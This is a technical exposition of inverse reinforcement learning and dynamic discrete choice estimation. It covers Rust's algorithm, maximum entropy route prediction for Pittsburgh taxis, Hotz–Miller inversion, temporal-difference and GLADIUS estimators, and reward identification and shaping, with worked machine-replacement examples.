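The update looks like an ad hoc correction, but it also climbs a likelihood. Let F(s, a) be the discounted feature total that the decision-maker can expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and let F(s) be its average over the actions that π might choose. The derivative of a log-sum is the average of the derivatives of its terms, weighted by the choice probabilities. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation with respect to θ therefore shows that the derivative of V(s) is F(s), and that the derivative of Q(s, a) is

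F(s, a) = f(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) F(s′)

Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the derivative of the log-probability of one recorded action is F(s, a) − F(s). Multiply this by βᵗ for the action in period t and add up over a long record. The result contains the features of every recorded action, plus the total expected from the next period onwards, minus F for the current period. If the states in the data follow one another as often as the transition probabilities imply, the total expected after each period cancels on average against F for the following period. What remains is

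Σ βᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) − F(s₀)

The first term is the observed feature total, and the second is the total predicted from the starting state, so the log-likelihood stops rising exactly when the two match.

This is Rust's likelihood, except that Rust counts every month equally, while matching discounted totals gives month t the weight βᵗ. The two can produce slightly different estimates in a small sample, but with enough data and a correct model, both give the same reward if the data determine one. The econometric version is more general in that maximizing a likelihood does not require the reward to be a weighted sum.

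### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The first large test, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the 2008 version of the method, which is equivalent here because turning into a street always leads to the same place. The researchers collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the roads around Pittsburgh as over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations.

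They discarded trips that were very short, circular or noisy, estimated the weights from a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the other 7,403. The model received the start and end of each trip and predicted the most likely route. They compared the model with three alternatives: the fastest route, a method that looks for a reward under which the drivers' routes score higher than all others by a clear margin, and the mistakes model from the previous section.

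| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Mistakes model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

On average, the model matched nearly 80 per cent of a route's distance, which Rawat and Rust report as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of the paths. It got about half of the trips right, even when up to a tenth of the distance could be wrong. It beat simply predicting the fastest route by 6 percentage points on distance and 10 on trips. It did better at estimating how likely each route was, giving the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the mistakes model did, on a geometric average.

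### The curse of dimensionality

Both methods require much more computation when the state has many variables. Rust needed 90 states because he recorded only mileage. Adding the engine's age, also in 90 intervals, would give 8,100 states, and a third such variable would give 729,000. With N intervals for each of d variables, there are Nᵈ states. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

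Without shortcuts, the computing time for a Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so going from 90 states to 8,100 multiplies it by 729,000. A solution that took Rust's computer a minute with 90 states would have taken more than a year with 8,100, and the outer loop would have needed many such solutions. Real problems often have structure that reduces this work. In the bus problem, a bus can move up by at most two intervals a month, and Rust found that exploiting this cut the solution time by half or more. In Pittsburgh, each road segment connects to only a few others, which made 300,000 states manageable.

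In 1989 Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can avoid the curse of dimensionality for all problems with continuous states. Their result concerns the hardest cases, so methods that exploit some regularity in a particular problem may still avoid it. One method approximates the values with a neural network, whose number of parameters need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. But the approximation introduces error, and training the network can be difficult. Another method stops the inner loop early. For example, guided cost learning, a 2016 method for robots with continuous movements, improves the policy for only a few rounds before it revises the reward again.

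### Attempts to remove the inner loop

In 2012 Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed treating the values as additional unknowns, an approach called *MPEC* (mathematical programming with equilibrium constraints). The computer searches over θ and Q together to maximize the likelihood, subject to Q satisfying the soft Bellman equation. Only the final θ and Q have to satisfy this equation, so the computer doesn't spend time solving the decision problem exactly for rewards it will discard.

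Su and Judd reported that this was much faster than Rust's algorithm. In 2016, Iskhakov and four co-authors, including Rust, replied that the comparison had used repeated substitution for Rust's inner loop, which is slow when β is close to 1. With Newton's method, which Rust's 1987 program had used, the two approaches took roughly the same time, and Rust's was faster on test problems with large samples. Rust had an interest in the outcome, but the explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated substitution and Newton's method.

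A later variant, Yao Luo and Peijun Sang's estimator (2024), replaces the constraint with a penalty. It approximates Q with a flexible function and subtracts from the log-likelihood a multiple of the amount by which the approximation violates the Bellman equation. In 2026 Oğuz and Bray introduced *unnested* fixed-point estimators, which avoid the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation in a dual form. According to Rawat and Rust, Oğuz and Bray report speeds up to a thousand times higher and can estimate rewards represented by neural networks. Given the MPEC episode, the obvious thing to check is how well the slower programs in that comparison were written.

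The same caution applies to *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024), which compares Rust's algorithm with the projection method of Abbeel and Ng. The projection method also solves the decision problem for each guessed reward, but it then simulates the resulting behaviour and totals the features instead of calculating a likelihood. It then draws a line from its best match so far to the new totals, finds the point on that line closest to the demonstrator's totals, and uses the remaining gap as the next guess at the reward.

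O'Briant simulated people moving around a grid of 25 squares and ran each comparison 20 times. She reports that the projection method was up to 27 times faster than Rust's algorithm and needed up to 20 times fewer solutions, with slightly lower accuracy. Those figures come from the smallest case, with three unknown rewards and 100 observations, where projection took 2 seconds and Rust's algorithm took 55. With five unknown rewards and 1,000 observations, projection took 386 seconds and Rust's algorithm took 66. Her version of Rust's algorithm also used repeated substitution in the inner loop. She recommends projection when there are many parameters to estimate, although her timings favor Rust's algorithm in that case.

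Her second result is that none of the methods she tried recovered the rewards reliably when a "wind", rather than taste shocks, made behaviour random. Half of the simulations used taste shocks and half used the wind, which blew people in a random direction 30 per cent of the time, as in the early inverse reinforcement learning papers. People who respond to taste shocks take the second-best action more often than the third-best, and the frequencies show how far apart the two are. The wind pushes people towards good and bad actions alike, so their departures from the best action don't show this difference. In O'Briant's examples, multiplying every reward by ten did not change behaviour in the wind.

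### Two large applications

Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza won the world computer shogi championship in 2006. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, has too many positions to solve, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted formula. Hoki had adjusted the weights until the moves that scored best tended to be the ones strong players had made in recorded games. In 2020 the economist Mitsuru Igami argued that this was essentially Rust's method, with the search through future moves as the inner loop and the adjustment of the weights as the outer loop.

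The two methods share a two-loop structure but estimate different things. Bonanza's search stopped after a few moves, so the inner loop never solved the game. Hoki also penalized weights that scored other moves above the expert's, rather than deriving the probability of each move from taste shocks. The reward in shogi is already known, since both players want to win. Hoki's weights estimate how promising a position is, which is closer to V than to r. They would help little in predicting how the same experts would play if the rules changed.

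The Google Maps route model is a more direct application, because nobody knows its reward in advance. Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google fitted its 360 million parameters by simplifying the inner loop. Their method computes a softmax policy, which takes a lot of computation, only for the first part of a journey. For the rest, it assumes that the traveller takes the single best route, which takes less computation to find. Lengthening the first part lets the model represent varied behaviour more accurately but makes it slower to estimate. They also merged road segments where travellers have no real choice and divided the world into regions that separate computers could process.

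The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in the share of recorded trips where the traveller's route exactly matched the one the model ranked best. The improvement was 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for motorcycles and scooters. Both figures are relative to the earlier method, so if that had matched 50 per cent of trips, the new one would match between 58 and 62 per cent. Exact matching is a stricter test of prediction than either of the Pittsburgh measures, but it does not measure whether travellers who followed the new suggestions arrived sooner or liked their journeys better.

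## Estimating rewards from choice probabilities without solving the problem each time

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to estimate a reward without solving the decision problem again for each trial value. They showed that people's choices reveal much about long-run values. An owner who keeps nine out of ten machines in good condition must expect keeping one to be worth more than replacing it, and the softmax formula gives the difference.

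### Reading values from frequencies

Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the odds between two actions gives

σ log[ π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Economists call this the *Hotz–Miller inversion*. Direct preference optimisation, a method of training language models on people's comparisons, uses a similar step. The machine owner replaces 10 per cent of good machines and 50 per cent of worn ones. With σ = 1, keeping a good machine is therefore worth log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, more to her than replacing it, and for a worn machine the two actions are worth the same. Solving her soft Bellman equation gave the same two differences.

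These are differences in Q, which includes future rewards as well as the immediate one. To separate the two, the analyst has to work out what each action leads to, which depends on what the owner will do later. The record shows how often she takes each action in each state, and the analyst can use those frequencies to project her behaviour forward without yet knowing her reward function.

### The two steps

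The first step is to estimate the choice probabilities and the transition probabilities. Counting is enough when there are few states. But Rust's bus records contain only 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage intervals, so at least 30 intervals have none, and the method can't use the logarithm of a zero probability. The analyst then has to fit a smooth curve that uses data from neighbouring intervals.

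The second step is easiest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · f(s, a). Rawat and Rust show that Q then splits into two parts. The first is θ · R(s, a), where R(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the person can expect after taking action a in state s:

R(s, a) = f(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) R(s′, a′)

The second part, C(s, a), is what she can expect to gain from future taste shocks. Since the shock to a chosen action averages −σ log π(a | s),

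C(s, a) = β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) [ −σ log π(a′ | s′) + C(s′, a′) ]

In both equations, the outer sum is over next states and the inner sum is over next actions. Neither equation contains θ, so the analyst solves them only once, before estimating θ. The analyst can then use standard software to estimate θ in an ordinary logit model, where the value of each action is θ · R(s, a) + C(s, a).

For the machine owner, suppose the analyst knows neither the cost of running a worn machine nor the cost of replacing one. The two features are then the number of periods in which she runs a worn machine and the number of replacements. Her replacement rates imply these discounted totals:

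| State and action | Periods running a worn machine | Replacements | Gain from future shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 3.011 | 3.309 | 5.142 |
| Good, replace | 2.680 | 4.044 | 4.899 |
| Worn, keep | 4.011 | 3.309 | 5.142 |
| Worn, replace | 2.680 | 4.044 | 4.899 |

Keeping a good machine rather than replacing it adds 0.331 periods with a worn machine, saves 0.735 replacements and adds 0.244 in shocks. Writing c for the running cost and k for the replacement cost, the two inverted differences become

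2.197 = −0.331c + 0.735k + 0.244 (good)

0 = −1.331c + 0.735k + 0.244 (worn)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = 2.20, and then k = 3.65. These are the costs used to construct the example, and the analyst has recovered them without solving the owner's problem.

Igami, who compared the shogi program Bonanza to Rust's algorithm, also compared this method to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks on about 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict the next move, which it did correctly 57 per cent of the time. Igami pointed out that this is a Hotz–Miller first step, because it estimates the probability of each action in each state without explaining why the players chose it. Go has far too many positions to estimate these probabilities by counting, so the network does the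 same job as the smooth curve in the bus example. The comparison is weaker for the second step, because Hotz and Miller used their probabilities to infer a reward, whereas DeepMind already knew the reward, which was winning, and used the network as a starting point for better play.

### The loss of precision and how to repair it

Errors in the first step carry over to the second, so Rawat and Rust describe the two-step estimator as less precise than Rust's. How much precision it loses depends on how the analyst turns probabilities into values.

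Suppose the analyst has only 40 months of records, 20 with a good machine and 20 with a worn one, and knows that a worn machine costs 2.20 to run. By chance, the owner replaced a good machine in 4 months instead of the expected 2, and a worn one in 10. With so few records, the two extra replacements lead Rust's algorithm to estimate the replacement cost at 3.25, somewhat below the true 3.65.

A quick version of the two-step method uses the fact that replacing either a worn or a good machine leads to a good one. The difference in value between a worn and a good machine is then log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, whereas the true difference is −1.61. This version treats the 20 per cent, which is wrong by chance, as the true probability, so the estimated cost falls to 2.74. The version with feature totals uses the same wrong probabilities but gives 3.24, almost the same as Rust's algorithm.

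The second version does better because it computes the value of the owner's estimated policy under each trial cost. Near the best policy, small changes in behaviour hardly change that value, just as small steps near the top of a hill hardly change altitude. Aguirregabiria and Mira proved in 2002 that, for this model, the derivative of the value with respect to the choice probabilities is zero at the solution. First-stage errors therefore have almost no effect on the estimate of θ in large samples.

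They still matter in small samples, so Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the calculation. Their *nested pseudo-likelihood* method uses the estimated θ and the softmax formula to compute new choice probabilities, recalculates the values from those, and estimates θ again. With a weighted-sum reward, the first round is the same as the feature-total method above. If the rounds converge, they give the same estimate as Rust's algorithm.

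The method can work even when the starting probabilities are badly wrong. With the longer record of 200 months and a starting guess that the owner replaces half of her machines whatever their condition, the first round gives a replacement cost of 3.19 and the second gives 3.65. The method also saves computation because it updates the policy only once per round.

### Learning from observed transitions

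Aguirregabiria and Mira's method still needs estimates of the transition probabilities. These are hard to get when the state contains many variables, because the curse of dimensionality also applies to the amount of data needed. Kang notes that the error of a flexible estimate typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−c/d), where N is the number of observations, d is the number of variables and c depends on how smooth the probabilities are. If c is 1, halving the error takes 4 times as much data with two variables and 1,024 times as much with ten.

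Reinforcement learning offers a way round this. The equation for R(s, a) needs the transition probabilities only to compute an average over next states, and the record already contains next states drawn with those probabilities. In 1988 Richard Sutton proposed *temporal-difference learning*, which compares an estimate with a revised one made a period later. For the feature totals, the temporal-difference error is

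δ = f(s, a) + β R(s′, a′) − R(s, a)

where s′ and a′ are the state and action that actually came next. The program then moves R(s, a) a small way in the direction of δ.

In the table above, an owner who keeps a good machine can expect 3.309 discounted replacements. Next period she has a worn machine. If she replaces it, the revised estimate is 0.9 × 4.044, or 3.640, so the error δ is 0.331. If she keeps it, the revised estimate is 0.9 × 3.309, or 2.978, and δ is −0.331. She does each half the time, so the errors cancel and the estimate stays the same on average, whereas the errors from a wrong estimate would not cancel.

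Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt brought this idea to dynamic discrete choice in 2019, with two ways of estimating the totals. In the first, *linear semi-gradient* learning, the analyst writes R(s, a) as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action, and picks the weights that make δ uncorrelated with each of those functions. This only requires solving a set of linear equations. In the second, *approximate value iteration*, the analyst uses the current estimate of R to compute f(s, a) + βR(s′, a′) for every recorded transition, fits a new R to the results by regression, and repeats until the estimates settle. Any regression method will do, including a neural network. After either method, the analyst estimates θ from a logit model, as before.

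Kang warns that both methods can fail and gives an example with two states. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The program represents their values as w and 2w. Every reward is zero, so w should be zero too. But with β at 0.99, an update in the first state moves w towards 0.99 × 2w, which is further from zero. If 99 per cent of the data come from the first state, w grows without limit.

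This happens because the data contain the states in different proportions from the process whose values the program is learning. Kang's warning applies to his rewritten version of the method, which follows only one action even though the data include people taking all of them. Adusumilli and Eckardt's equations follow the person's next recorded action. If the data also contain each state about as often as the person's behaviour would produce it in the long run, Kang's convergence result rules out this kind of failure. A short panel of new buses wouldn't meet that condition, since it contains few high-mileage engines. Even when the estimates converge, they reach the right answer only if the chosen functions can represent it.

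Adusumilli and Eckardt also correct for first-stage error. The zero-derivative result limits the effect on θ of small errors in the choice probabilities, but not of errors in approximating R. Their correction adds a term to the equation for θ so that the equation's derivative with respect to the first-stage estimates is also zero. Small first-stage errors then affect θ only through their squares and products, so errors of around 10 per cent have effects of around 1 per cent.

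### Why squared errors mislead

Training one network for Q by minimising the average squared temporal-difference error gives the wrong answer, however much data the analyst has.

The first engine example shows why. A fresh engine was worth −32.5 and a worn one −37.5, which satisfy Bellman's equation exactly. But the analyst sees only one outcome at a time. If a fresh engine stays fresh, the error is −1 + 0.9 × (−32.5) + 32.5, or 2.25, and if it wears, the error is −2.25. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the errors average zero, but their squares average 5.06.

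In general, the expected squared temporal-difference error is

(Bellman error)² + β² × variance of V(s′)

where the Bellman error is the amount by which Q fails Bellman's equation, and the variance is over the next states that may follow s and a. A constant second term would do no harm. But it depends on the values that the network is learning, so the network can lower its average error by making those values too similar. In the engine example, it would understate how much worse a worn engine is than a fresh one. Two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. Kang points out that a historical record never supplies the second.

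Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, deal with the variance by estimating it. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, uses a second network, ζ(s, a), to predict the average value of the next state. The corrected loss is

δ² − β² [ V(s′) − ζ(s, a) ]²

with δ now the temporal-difference error for Q. When ζ is accurate, the second term averages exactly the unwanted variance. For the fresh engine, ζ would be −35, the prediction would miss by 2.5 either way, and 0.81 × 6.25 is the 5.06 that has to go. The algorithm alternates between improving ζ's predictions and adjusting Q to reduce the corrected loss. András Antos and colleagues had proposed a similar correction for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2008, and warned that it could be costly to compute.

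GLADIUS minimises the sum of two losses. One is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, which determines the differences in Q between actions. Minimising that alone would be behavioural cloning. The other is the corrected squared Bellman error, and it applies only to an *anchor action*, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. This determines the level of Q. The remaining rewards then follow from

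r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β × expected V(s′)

and a second network trained on all the recorded actions already supplies the expected value.

Kang and colleagues prove that the error in Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and that gradient steps reach the best solution instead of stopping at a local one. The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the loss can be nearly flat only near its minimum. It also assumes that people choose by the softmax rule, that the analyst knows β and the anchor rewards, and that the networks can represent the true Q. Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of Rust's bus problem and of a version with a far larger state space. Those simulations satisfy the behavioural assumptions by construction, so they test the computation but not whether real choices fit the model.

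An analyst who estimates rewards without transition probabilities may still need them later. Kang and colleagues note that if a public measure changes only the reward, as a subsidy for new engines does, the analyst can add the subsidy to the inferred rewards and find the new policy from the same recorded transitions. But if engines start to wear out faster, the recorded transitions no longer apply, and the analyst needs a model of the new ones.

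### Confidence intervals for flexible estimates

Machine-learning methods usually estimate a reward without measuring the uncertainty of the estimate. Rust calculated standard errors by assuming that a formula with a few parameters was right. A neural network requires a much weaker assumption, but it smooths the data, which biases its estimates. This bias shrinks with more data, but often more slowly than the random error, in which case an ordinary confidence interval would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

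van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to remove most of this bias from quantities such as the value of a policy. The analyst fits the choice probabilities and values on one part of the records and uses the rest to check them. The check compares each recorded month with the model's predictions. Did the person take each action as often as predicted, and was the next state worth what the model expected? The analyst weights each discrepancy by its importance for the quantity of interest. For the value of a policy, a discrepancy counts for more if that policy would reach the state and action more often than the record does. Adding the weighted average to the first estimate removes the largest part of the bias, and the variation between people gives the width of the interval.

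The remaining error consists mostly of products of two errors, so each can be fairly large. With 10,000 people in the data, random error is on the order of 1 per cent. The error in the choice probabilities must be smaller than about 10 per cent, since 10 per cent of 10 per cent is 1 per cent.

The method uses log π(a | s) in place of the missing reward. This gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as β and the transition probabilities stay the same. For the owner of a good machine, never replacing is worth 16.68 more than always replacing, whether the values are calculated from her true costs or from the logarithms of her choice probabilities.

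van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with two continuous state variables and four actions, repeating each test 300 times. One target was the value of a fixed policy, and the other was the value to someone who chooses again after conditions change.

| Target | People | Bias before correction | Bias after correction | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
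| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| New choices | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| New choices | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

With 10,000 people, the correction removed more than four-fifths of the bias in both cases. With 2,500 people, it removed little of the bias for the fixed policy, and in the second case the intervals missed the true value twice as often as they should have.

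They also returned to the subject of Hotz and Miller's original paper, the contraceptive choices of American couples. They reconstructed records of 2,104 couples from surveys in 1970 and 1975. Each year a couple chose no contraception, temporary contraception or sterilisation. With β at 0.95, removing sterilisation from the options changed the expected discounted number of births per couple by −0.004 (95 per cent interval −0.019 to 0.011). According to the model, most couples who would have chosen sterilisation used temporary contraception instead.

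The interval covers only sampling error. If couples who chose sterilisation were unusually determined to have no more children, in ways the surveys didn't record, the shocks would persist from year to year and the softmax model would be wrong. The couples' value from systematic reward rises by 0.385 when they lose the option of sterilisation, but they are not better off overall, because nobody in the model can gain from losing an option. The figure rises because it leaves out the taste shocks, which are the reason some couples wanted sterilisation.

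### Beliefs and missing data

All these methods assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about transitions equal the true probabilities. This assumption is easier to overlook when a method uses raw transitions. Rust's algorithm takes the transition probabilities as a separate input, which the analyst can replace with a different set of beliefs, but a temporal-difference method has no such input because it learns directly from observed transitions.

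Suppose every replacement works, but the machine owner believes that one in five is defective and will leave her with a worn machine. If she still replaces 10 per cent of good machines and 50 per cent of worn ones, her true replacement cost must be 3.36. An analyst who uses the recorded transitions would estimate 3.65, and so treat her pessimism as part of the cost.

The methods also depend on which states and actions the data cover. Kang and colleagues' guarantee covers only states that people in the record can reach. The confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues require every action to have a reasonable probability in every state, and every state to be able to follow any other. Rust's bus problem fails the second requirement, since mileage rises only a little each month. It would also be difficult for GLADIUS, because Kang names replacement as the natural anchor action, so the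 part of the loss that determines the level of Q would have to rely on Zurcher's 60 replacements.

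## What choices can and cannot determine about the reward

Every estimate so far has relied on something outside the record of choices. Rust set the running cost of a new engine to zero, and GLADIUS needs an action whose reward the analyst already knows. Economists say a quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Choices alone do not identify a reward, and the model shows exactly how much information is missing.

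### Counting the unknowns

Suppose the analyst knows β, σ and the transition probabilities. With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find. The record gives a probability for each action in each state, but the probabilities within a state add up to 1, so only S × (A − 1) of them are free. This leaves the analyst S numbers short, one for each state. The machine owner's problem has four rewards but only two free probabilities, the replacement rates in the two states. Rust's bus problem, with 90 mileage intervals and two actions, has 180 rewards and 90 free probabilities.

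The Hotz–Miller inversion turns choice probabilities into differences in Q between actions in the same state, so what is missing is how good each state is overall. Since σ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For any function V, the reward r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′) | s, a] fits the observed policy π. Under this reward, r(s, a) plus the discounted future value equals σ log π(a | s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of these terms over actions, scaled by σ, is V(s) because the probabilities add up to 1, so V satisfies the soft Bellman equation and the resulting policy is π. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) states as a theorem that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any β below 1 and any V,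 exactly one reward produces that policy and that V.

### Reward shaping

Machine-learning researchers found the same freedom while trying to make programs learn faster. A program that learns by trial and error can take a very long time to reach a goal if it is rewarded only at the end, so programmers add small rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. A careless addition changes what the program learns to do. If the program gains a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for steps away, it can collect points forever by going in circles.

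*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions to the reward are safe, meaning that they leave the best plan unchanged. The programmer can choose any function h of the state, called a *potential*, and add βh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the first addition is βh(s₁) − h(s₀). The second is βh(s₂) − h(s₁), which is worth β²h(s₂) − βh(s₁) at the start, so the terms in h(s₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −h(s₀). Every plan from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. According to the paper, no other addition is guaranteed to be safe unless the programmer knows more about the decision problem.

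For example, suppose the machine owner had to pay 1 in every period that she began with a worn machine, and received 0.9 whenever her action would leave her with one. Keeping a machine would then bring in 0.9 now and cost 1 next period. With β at 0.9, that later cost is worth 0.9 now, so the two cancel and she would make the same decisions as before.

In economics, Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) proved the corresponding result for choices with taste shocks. Adding β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) to the reward lowers every Q in state s by h(s). The log-sum falls by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change.

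The converse also holds. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same probabilities, the formula above applies to both, and subtracting one version from the other gives

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = [V₁(s) − V₂(s)] − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)]

This is the shaping term with h = V₂ − V₁, so the rewards that fit a given record are exactly those that differ from one another by a shaping term. The potential h has one value for each state, which accounts for all S missing numbers.

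### Three sets of costs from one record

In the earlier example, the machine owner replaces 10 per cent of good machines and 50 per cent of worn ones, with β = 0.9 and σ = 1.

Suppose the analyst has an anchor action a*, with a known reward in every state. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

V(s) = r(s, a*) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) − σ log π(a* | s)

This is one equation for each state, with V as the only unknown. Kang proves that this system has exactly one solution, by the same argument used for Bellman's equation. Once the analyst has V, the formula for r gives all the other rewards.

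If invoices show that a replacement costs 3.646 whatever the machine's condition, replacing is the anchor action. It always leads to a good machine, so

V(good) = −3.646 + 0.9 V(good) + 2.303, which gives −13.43

V(worn) = −3.646 + 0.9 × (−13.43) + 0.693 = −15.04

where 2.303 and 0.693 are minus the logarithms of 0.1 and 0.5. The rewards for keeping a machine follow:

r(good, keep) = −0.105 − 13.43 + 0.9 × 15.04 = 0

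r(worn, keep) = −0.693 − 15.04 + 0.9 × 15.04 = −2.20

These are the costs used to construct the example.

Now suppose there are no invoices, and the analyst assumes that keeping a machine costs nothing in either state. Keeping is now the anchor action, and it always leads to a worn machine:

V(worn) = 0.9 V(worn) + 0.693, which gives 6.93

V(good) = 0.9 × 6.93 + 0.105 = 6.34

r(good, replace) = −2.303 + 6.34 − 0.9 × 6.34 = −1.67

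r(worn, replace) = −0.693 + 6.93 − 0.9 × 6.34 = 0.53

A third analyst sets V to zero in both states without looking for an anchor. Each reward is then the logarithm of the corresponding choice probability.

| | Invoices fix the replacement cost | Keeping assumed free | Logarithms of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Replace a good machine | −3.65 | −1.67 | −2.30 |
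| Keep a worn machine | −2.20 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Replace a worn machine | −3.65 | 0.53 | −0.69 |
| Value of a good machine | −13.43 | 6.34 | 0 |
| Value of a worn machine | −15.04 | 6.93 | 0 |

All three sets of rewards imply replacement rates of exactly 10 and 50 per cent, but they don't all lead to the same predictions when circumstances change. A potential of −19.78 for a good machine and −21.98 for a worn one turns the first column into the second.

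In the second column, the owner implausibly seems to enjoy replacing a worn machine and to value a worn machine more than a good one. She actually replaces worn machines because they cost 2.20 to run, but the analyst ruled this out by assuming that keeping a machine is free. The model can then fit her choices only if replacement is rewarding in itself. Anyone who knows about machines would notice the problem, but no amount of data on her choices would reveal it. The analyst might not notice a similar mistake with less familiar rewards, such as a patient's reasons for skipping a treatment.

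### Knowing some of the rewards

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because any pattern of choices is compatible with it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits perfectly. The two descriptions are consistent, because an assumption compatible with any pattern of choices can't be tested with choice data.

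The habit of setting one action's reward to zero comes from models of one-off choices, where it is harmless because only the differences between options matter. In a repeated problem, it also implies that the action gives the same immediate reward in every state. This is wrong for doing nothing about a machine that wears out, because the owner still has to run it and the reward depends on how worn it is. Fixing an action's reward is credible when the analyst has outside evidence of that reward in each state, such as a price list for replacement machines. Even then, the price leaves out any production lost while the new machine is installed.

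An exit option with a known payoff is an especially convenient anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which readers of serialized fiction decide after each episode whether to continue. Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. The Q-value of stopping is therefore zero, so the value of being at a given point s in the story is −σ log π(stop | s).

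Suppose a fifth of readers stop after each episode, β is 0.9 and σ is 1. Having the choice is worth log 5, or 1.61, and reading on has a Q of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Subtracting the discounted value of the next choice, 0.9 × 1.61, leaves a reward of −0.06 for the next episode. The cost of access slightly outweighs the pleasure of that episode, and readers go on for the sake of later ones. An analyst who assumed that readers don't look ahead would have counted the whole 1.39 as enjoyment of the next episode.

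The exit assumption is credible if readers stop for good and their alternatives are equally good at every point in the story. It fails if they come back a month later, or if they tend to stop when a rival series begins.

The analyst doesn't need to know the reward of any single action. van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to know the average reward, in each state, under some reference policy ν:

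Σ ν(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

where the sum runs over actions and the analyst knows both ν and g. An anchor action is the special case in which ν always takes the same action. Another common choice is to assume that the rewards in each state average zero. For the machine owner, that would make keeping worth 1.33 and replacing −1.33 when the machine is good, and 0.23 and −0.23 when it is worn. There is no reason to believe these numbers, since nothing about machines makes their costs average zero. The condition is much more useful when g comes from measurement. If a company had once replaced machines at random and recorded the full cost of each decision, the average cost for machines in each condition would supply g.

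### Restricting the form of the reward

An analyst can instead assume that the reward follows a formula with a few parameters. In the bus study, Rust estimated the payoff from replacing an engine, although Kang says it was part of the model and not something to estimate. Rust could estimate it because he assumed that a replacement cost the same at every mileage and that running costs followed a simple curve starting at zero. When that curve was a straight line, he had two parameters to explain 90 probabilities.

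For choices to determine the reward, its formula has to rule out every shaping term. Having fewer parameters than free probabilities doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the analyst knows that a worn machine costs 2.20 more to run than a good one, and wants to estimate the cost of running a good machine and the cost of replacing any machine. There are two unknowns and two replacement rates, but raising both unknown costs by 1 lowers every reward by 1. This change is a shaping term with a constant potential, so the record can't determine either cost.

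Applied models often combine an assumed formula for the reward with data other than choices. In a retirement model that Aguirregabiria and Mira describe, the reward is expected consumption raised to some power, multiplied by a factor for health, marriage and age, minus a fixed cost of working. This formula has six parameters. The researchers also observe earnings and know the pension rules, so they can calculate much of what a person gains by working another year without inferring it from her choices. Their estimate of how much she dislikes working still depends on the formula. If work becomes more tiring with age, a model that holds the cost of working fixed will attribute the effect to something else.

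A formula for the reward is most credible when its shape comes from knowledge of the subject, as when an engineer knows how wear affects fuel use. A formula can also fail to fit the data, so it is easier to test than an anchor. But Rust could not reject any of the cost curves he managed to estimate, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular curve.

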